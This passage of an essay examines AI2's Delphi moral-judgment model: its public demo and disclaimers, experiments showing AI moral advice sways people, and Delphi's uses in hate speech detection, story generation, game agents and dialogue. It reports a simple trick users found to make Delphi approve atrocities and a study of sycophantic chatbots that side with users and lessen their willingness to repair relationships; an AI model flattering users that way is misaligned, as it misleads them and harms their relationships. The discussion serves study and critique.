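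The demo did contribute to research, because its users' queries, more than four million by mid-2022, supplied the new training data for Delphi+, the difficult cases for testing Delphi-Hybrid and the situations in ValuePrism. The queries also showed how much worse Delphi did outside the laboratory, which tests on held-out Norm Bank items could not have revealed. GeekWire reports that Delphi agreed with people's norms 92.1% of the time in the original tests but only a little over 80% of the time in public use. If that rate held for the roughly three million different queries of the first few weeks, Delphi gave more than half a million answers that people would have rejected.

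The builders could probably have learned much of this before releasing Delphi to the public. A few dozen invited testers told to break the model would likely have found the trick of adding a happy clause to an atrocity. Brett Karlan and Colin Allen, who study the philosophy of cognitive science at the University of Pittsburgh, asked in an essay for Carnegie Council why the limitations were not obvious before the release. Microsoft had already had to withdraw Tay for similar reasons. The builders conceded in a blog post that they had made mistakes, and said they were surprised by how hard people tried to expose Delphi's flaws. AI2 seems to have accepted the general point, since GeekWire reports that it was adjusting its review process for new public programs, though the article gives no details.

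AI2's descriptions also remained ambiguous. In December 2021, well after the disclaimers went up, AI2 told newsletter readers that Delphi was "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes". Someone with a moral question could reasonably take that as an invitation to ask Delphi for advice.

In 2021 the builders said that giving advice was outside Delphi's purpose. By 2025 their position had changed slightly. Jiang and colleagues write in the journal article that Delphi is "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions, and that theorists and society should debate whether a better successor might one day advise people directly. "Not ready" suggests that the obstacle is at least partly quality. This position is more candid, because the builders had never shown that a better model would be unsuitable for advice. But it makes the prototype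 defense temporary, because a critic who objects to automated moral advice in principle will object to the successor too.

### Would users believe it anyway?

Karlan and Allen thought the disclaimers would be least effective for the people who most needed them. Visitors who set out to trick Delphi discovered how unreliable it was, but someone who asked a sincere question and got a sensible answer might never find the flaws. That person would be more inclined to credit what they called the "hyperbolically named moral oracle" with some moral authority. Karlan told Futurism that people who know little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and think the statement had moral authority, regardless of any disclaimers on the website.

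Choi responded to this kind of worry in GeekWire by saying that people also deal with each other in ethically informed ways without anyone becoming an authority over the rest. Teaching a child right from wrong does not turn the child into a moral authority either. Choi is right that moral training does not confer authority, but Karlan and Allen were predicting what users would believe, and the comparison with a child helps less with that. People have a good idea of how much a child knows, but few visitors could have judged how much a model trained on 1.7 million items had learned.

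The GeekWire article somewhat supports the prediction. The writer knew that Delphi was a research project and explained why it was not an authority. But when Delphi answered that states shouldn't jail drug addicts and that universal healthcare should be a basic human right, the writer concluded that it had done remarkably well. Many Americans would disagree with both answers. Even a sympathetic and well-informed user had apparently judged Delphi by whether its political answers were agreeable.

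Karlan and Allen also criticized the 2021 paper's scholarship. It contrasted "top-down" with "bottom-up" ethics without mentioning that these terms came from two decades of work on machine morality, or that this work had given reasons to think neither approach was sufficient alone. Allen had a personal stake, having written *Moral Machines* (2009) with Wendell Wallach. The builders accepted the criticism. Their journal article cites the book several times and, like it, favors combining the two approaches.

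### Experiments on moral advice from AI

Experiments since 2021 have tested Karlan and Allen's prediction on other systems. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, reports the best-known one. The researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked for a judgment on one of two trolley dilemmas, either diverting a runaway trolley toward one person or pushing a stranger in front of it.

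The advice shifted people's judgments in both versions, and in the case of pushing the stranger it changed which answer the majority gave. It made little difference whether the researchers told participants that the advice came from a chatbot or from a human moral adviser. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, which cannot have been true of all of them.

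Unlike ChatGPT, Delphi gives a verdict without any argument, but this may not make it less persuasive. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same three researchers found that participants followed advice without reasons about as readily as advice with reasons. This was also true when participants thought the advice came from a human. The researchers suspect that any advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. This is a problem for the prototype defense, because a phrase as short as "it's okay" may be enough to sway people. It also suggests a different explanation from Karlan's. People may follow a verdict because it relieves them of a hard choice, without believing that its source has any authority.

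Trolley dilemmas probably exaggerate the effect, since most people have no settled view on them and nothing to lose by changing their answer. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied more ordinary conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom most outside readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

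| Effect of a reply that takes the user's side | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were measured against people who got a less flattering reply. They were much smaller when people discussed their own lives, but one conversation still left those people a tenth less willing to make up, which is a lot given how many people now take such questions to chatbots. Delphi's builders had not trained it to flatter anyone, but users could easily get the same result by telling the story from their own side, because its verdict often depended on the phrasing.

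Advice can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid more than 1,500 people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty made people lie more, but advice encouraging honesty did not make them lie less. Human-written advice had similar effects. If this holds generally, a moral adviser that is usually right could still do net harm, because people would be influenced more when it wrongly permits something than when it rightly forbids it.

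### Do labels and warnings help?

In these studies, telling people that a machine wrote the advice did little to reduce its influence. It made little difference to the trolley judgments, and Leib and colleagues detected no effect on lying. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) is the largest direct test. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments shifted support by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds.

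None of these labels is quite like Delphi's disclaimer, from which visitors learned that the system had serious limitations and that they should not take its advice. "An expert AI model" is closer to a recommendation than a warning, and a policy argument persuades partly through facts whose value doesn't depend on who states them.

An earlier study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), comes closer. Participants received advice on an ethical dilemma from an algorithm. Some also learned facts about its training data that gave them good reason to distrust it, but they trusted the advice anyway. This supports Karlan and Allen fairly directly, although a reason to distrust advice is weaker than an instruction not to use it. An easy, direct test would be to show people Delphi's verdicts with and without the three checkboxes and measure how far their own judgments move.

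The evidence so far suggests that the builders' disclaimers were honest but probably not very effective. If someone ignores a clear warning, the builders are still less responsible for what follows than if they had given none. But they could not rely on warnings to keep people from using a public demo as an adviser. Limiting access to researchers would have done that better, but it would have prevented most of the four million queries.

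### What Delphi added to other systems

The builders were much more enthusiastic about Delphi as a part of other systems. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues report two of their own experiments under the heading "Positive downstream impact" and cite two more by other teams that included some of the same people.

The builders' first experiment was on detecting hate speech. They used two collections of posts. In Dynahate, people and a model had worked together to produce posts that are hard to classify, in four rounds of increasing difficulty. Latent Hatred contains indirect hate speech from hate groups and their followers on Twitter. The builders trained Delphi on a small number of labeled posts and compared it with Unicorn and T5-11B after the same training. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall R (the share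 of hateful posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The journal article reports the gains as percentages of the best rival's score. The 2022 paper gives the scores themselves, so readers can work out the gains in points.

| Test posts | Training posts | Relative gain | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynahate | 100 from each of the four rounds | 4.05% | 3.2 |
| Latent Hatred | 100 from Latent Hatred | 5.81% | 3.9 |
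| Dynahate | 100 from the first round only | 8.51% | 5.3 |
| Latent Hatred | 100 from Dynahate's first round | 1.31% | 0.9 |

Delphi came first each time, and the gain of 5.3 points is respectable. The last row is the hardest test because the model had seen no posts from that collection, and there its lead was only 0.9 points. If that were a difference in accuracy, it would amount to about nine of the 1,015 posts in the test set.

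It is also unclear whether moral training produced these gains. Norm Bank includes 28,000 items made from social media posts and labeled for offensiveness, which is very close to detecting hate speech. Unicorn and T5-11B had not seen these items. The builders could have tested whether the items alone explained the gains by training Unicorn only on them. If Unicorn had then matched Delphi, the other 1.6 million judgments would have added nothing to hate speech detection.

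In the other experiment, Delphi helped to choose the next sentence of GPT-2's stories. The builders made 100 stories this way and asked three people to rate each one. The raters scored how caring, fair, loyal and decent the characters' behavior was, and whether the characters were better or worse off at the end. These stories scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher than those of the strongest rival method. Language quality, which included how interesting the stories were, did not drop.

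One of the rival systems chose sentences by how positive their sentiment was. Delphi beat it, so Delphi did more than make the stories cheerful, which is good evidence that the model picks up something specifically moral. It is less clear that anyone needs the result. Children's stories might benefit, but much fiction depends on people behaving badly, and a higher score for kindness does not make a story more ethical to tell.

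### Games and conversations

Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues, in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), applied the same idea to agents that act in text adventure games, where a player types commands such as "take lamp" and the program describes what happens. An agent that learns from points alone will steal or kill if the game rewards it. The researchers' agent, GALAD, uses the social knowledge in a language model to restrict itself to actions that are acceptable in context. They tested it on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 games in which Hendrycks and colleagues had marked thousands of harmful and helpful actions.

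GALAD committed 25% fewer harmful acts than strong rival methods and did 4% better at the games. This is the most convincing of the four applications, partly because the agent behaved better without performing worse. Other people had also decided in advance which actions counted as harmful, so the test did not depend on Delphi's moral judgments. A game is still a forgiving test, because the text describes most of what matters and nobody gets hurt when the model is wrong.

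*ProsocialDialog* (2022), by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, addressed the tendency of chatbots of the time to agree with whatever a user wrote, including plans to hurt someone. The researchers collected 58,000 conversations in which one speaker writes something problematic and the other pushes back, citing a social rule. They used Delphi as the starting point for Canary, a model that reads a conversation, judges whether it needs intervention, and writes a relevant rule of thumb. A second model then takes the rule into account in its reply. Raters judged the replies of general language models to be significantly more prosocial when the models were given Canary's rules.

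Canary also shows why the builders could not separate giving moral advice from serving as a component of other systems. Suppose a user writes that they intend to read a partner's messages in secret. Canary supplies a rule about respecting privacy, and the chatbot tells the user not to do it. To an engineer, Canary, a descendant of Delphi, is a component, but the user has received moral advice with no disclaimer and no sign that a moral model was involved. A chatbot that never did this would have to ignore such messages or approve of them, which is hardly better. So the builders cannot both reject advice as a use of Delphi and promote its use in dialogue, unless "advice" means only what people get by asking Delphi directly.

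The separation between a research prototype and a part of other systems can also fail. The demo's website fetched its answers through an interface that other programs could use. An outside programmer published a small npm package, *delphi-ai*, that for a time let any developer build the prototype into their own software with a few lines of code and without ticking a box. The package's page now warns that it is permanently broken, and nothing suggests that anyone built an important product on it.

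### Contesting a verdict inside a system

Talat and colleagues thought that using a moral model as a component was more dangerous than showing its verdicts on a website. A visitor to Ask Delphi can at least see the verdict and dismiss it. Inside an autonomous system, other software hides the moral prediction, so people affected by the outcome have little chance to contest it "on principled grounds" and may not even know that the system made a moral judgment.

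Their charge that nobody is accountable also matters most here. Crowdworkers could in principle answer for their own judgments, but not for the new verdicts a model derives from them, and the model cannot be held responsible for anything. The verdict is not any company's official view either, since it is supposed to express common sense. Responsibility appears to be spread over everybody, and in practice a person with a complaint has nobody to take it to.

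The last step is too strong. Whoever puts the model into a product can be held responsible for that product. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In Europe, as Talat and colleagues mention, data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice extended this in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a company could not always avoid responsibility by claiming that a moral score was just one input.

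These rights cover only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting a loan application. A chatbot expressing disapproval or removing the villain from a story does not qualify.

Their point about principled grounds is stronger. Suppose a platform's Delphi-based detector removes a post in which a Roma woman quotes a slur to condemn it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform has to give her a reason and disclose that it used software, and a larger platform must let her appeal to a process that is not fully automated. A moderator reads the post and restores it, but she has not contested the moral judgment that led to the removal, because nobody can tell her what it was. The detector will do the same to the next person who quotes a slur unless somebody notices the pattern across many appeals.

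If the platform had used a written rule, such as "remove any post containing this word", she could have pointed out what was wrong with it, and the platform could have fixed it for everyone. The hate speech detector and the story program use Delphi's output as a number or a label, which gives a critic no stated rule to dispute. Canary, by contrast, writes out a rule in plain English before the chatbot replies. A developer could show that rule to the user, or at least keep a record of it, so that a person could object that the rule was wrong or did not apply.

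Choi also raised the possibility in GeekWire of explaining a verdict by pointing to similar examples in Norm Bank. People could then dispute a specific example, such as a crowdworker's judgment that was careless or concerned a different kind of case. But the similar examples might not be the ones that caused the verdict, and correcting one would not change the model until somebody retrained it.

### The builders' reply and the open release

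The builders replied that humans should decide whether and how to use a model's moral sense. That is a sensible limit on machines, but the humans who decide are the developers and companies that install the model. The critics were mostly concerned about the people its verdicts affect, such as the woman whose post was deleted, and the reply gives those people no say. To meet the objection, the builders would have had to add that a system should disclose its moral verdicts to the people affected, and that a named person should have the power to overrule those verdicts.

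Jiang and colleagues made Delphi unusually open to criticism from researchers by releasing the code, the models and Norm Bank. They present the release as a way to continue the discussion in public. It let outsiders give Delphi psychological questionnaires, compare its judgments with those of volunteers in other countries, and read the data behind it. Much of what is known about Delphi's biases comes from this work. The release is also the best support for the claim that Delphi was a research project, because a company selling moral advice would have had little reason to help its critics.

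An open release also weakens the builders' control over the model, because anyone able to run it can decide whether and how to use it. To get Norm Bank, researchers must fill in a form that records who they are and limits them to research. The article mentions no such form for the code or the models. A form can discourage misuse by people who give their real names and intend to keep their promises, but it can't stop a developer who already has a copy from putting Delphi into a product, and the builders would probably never find out.
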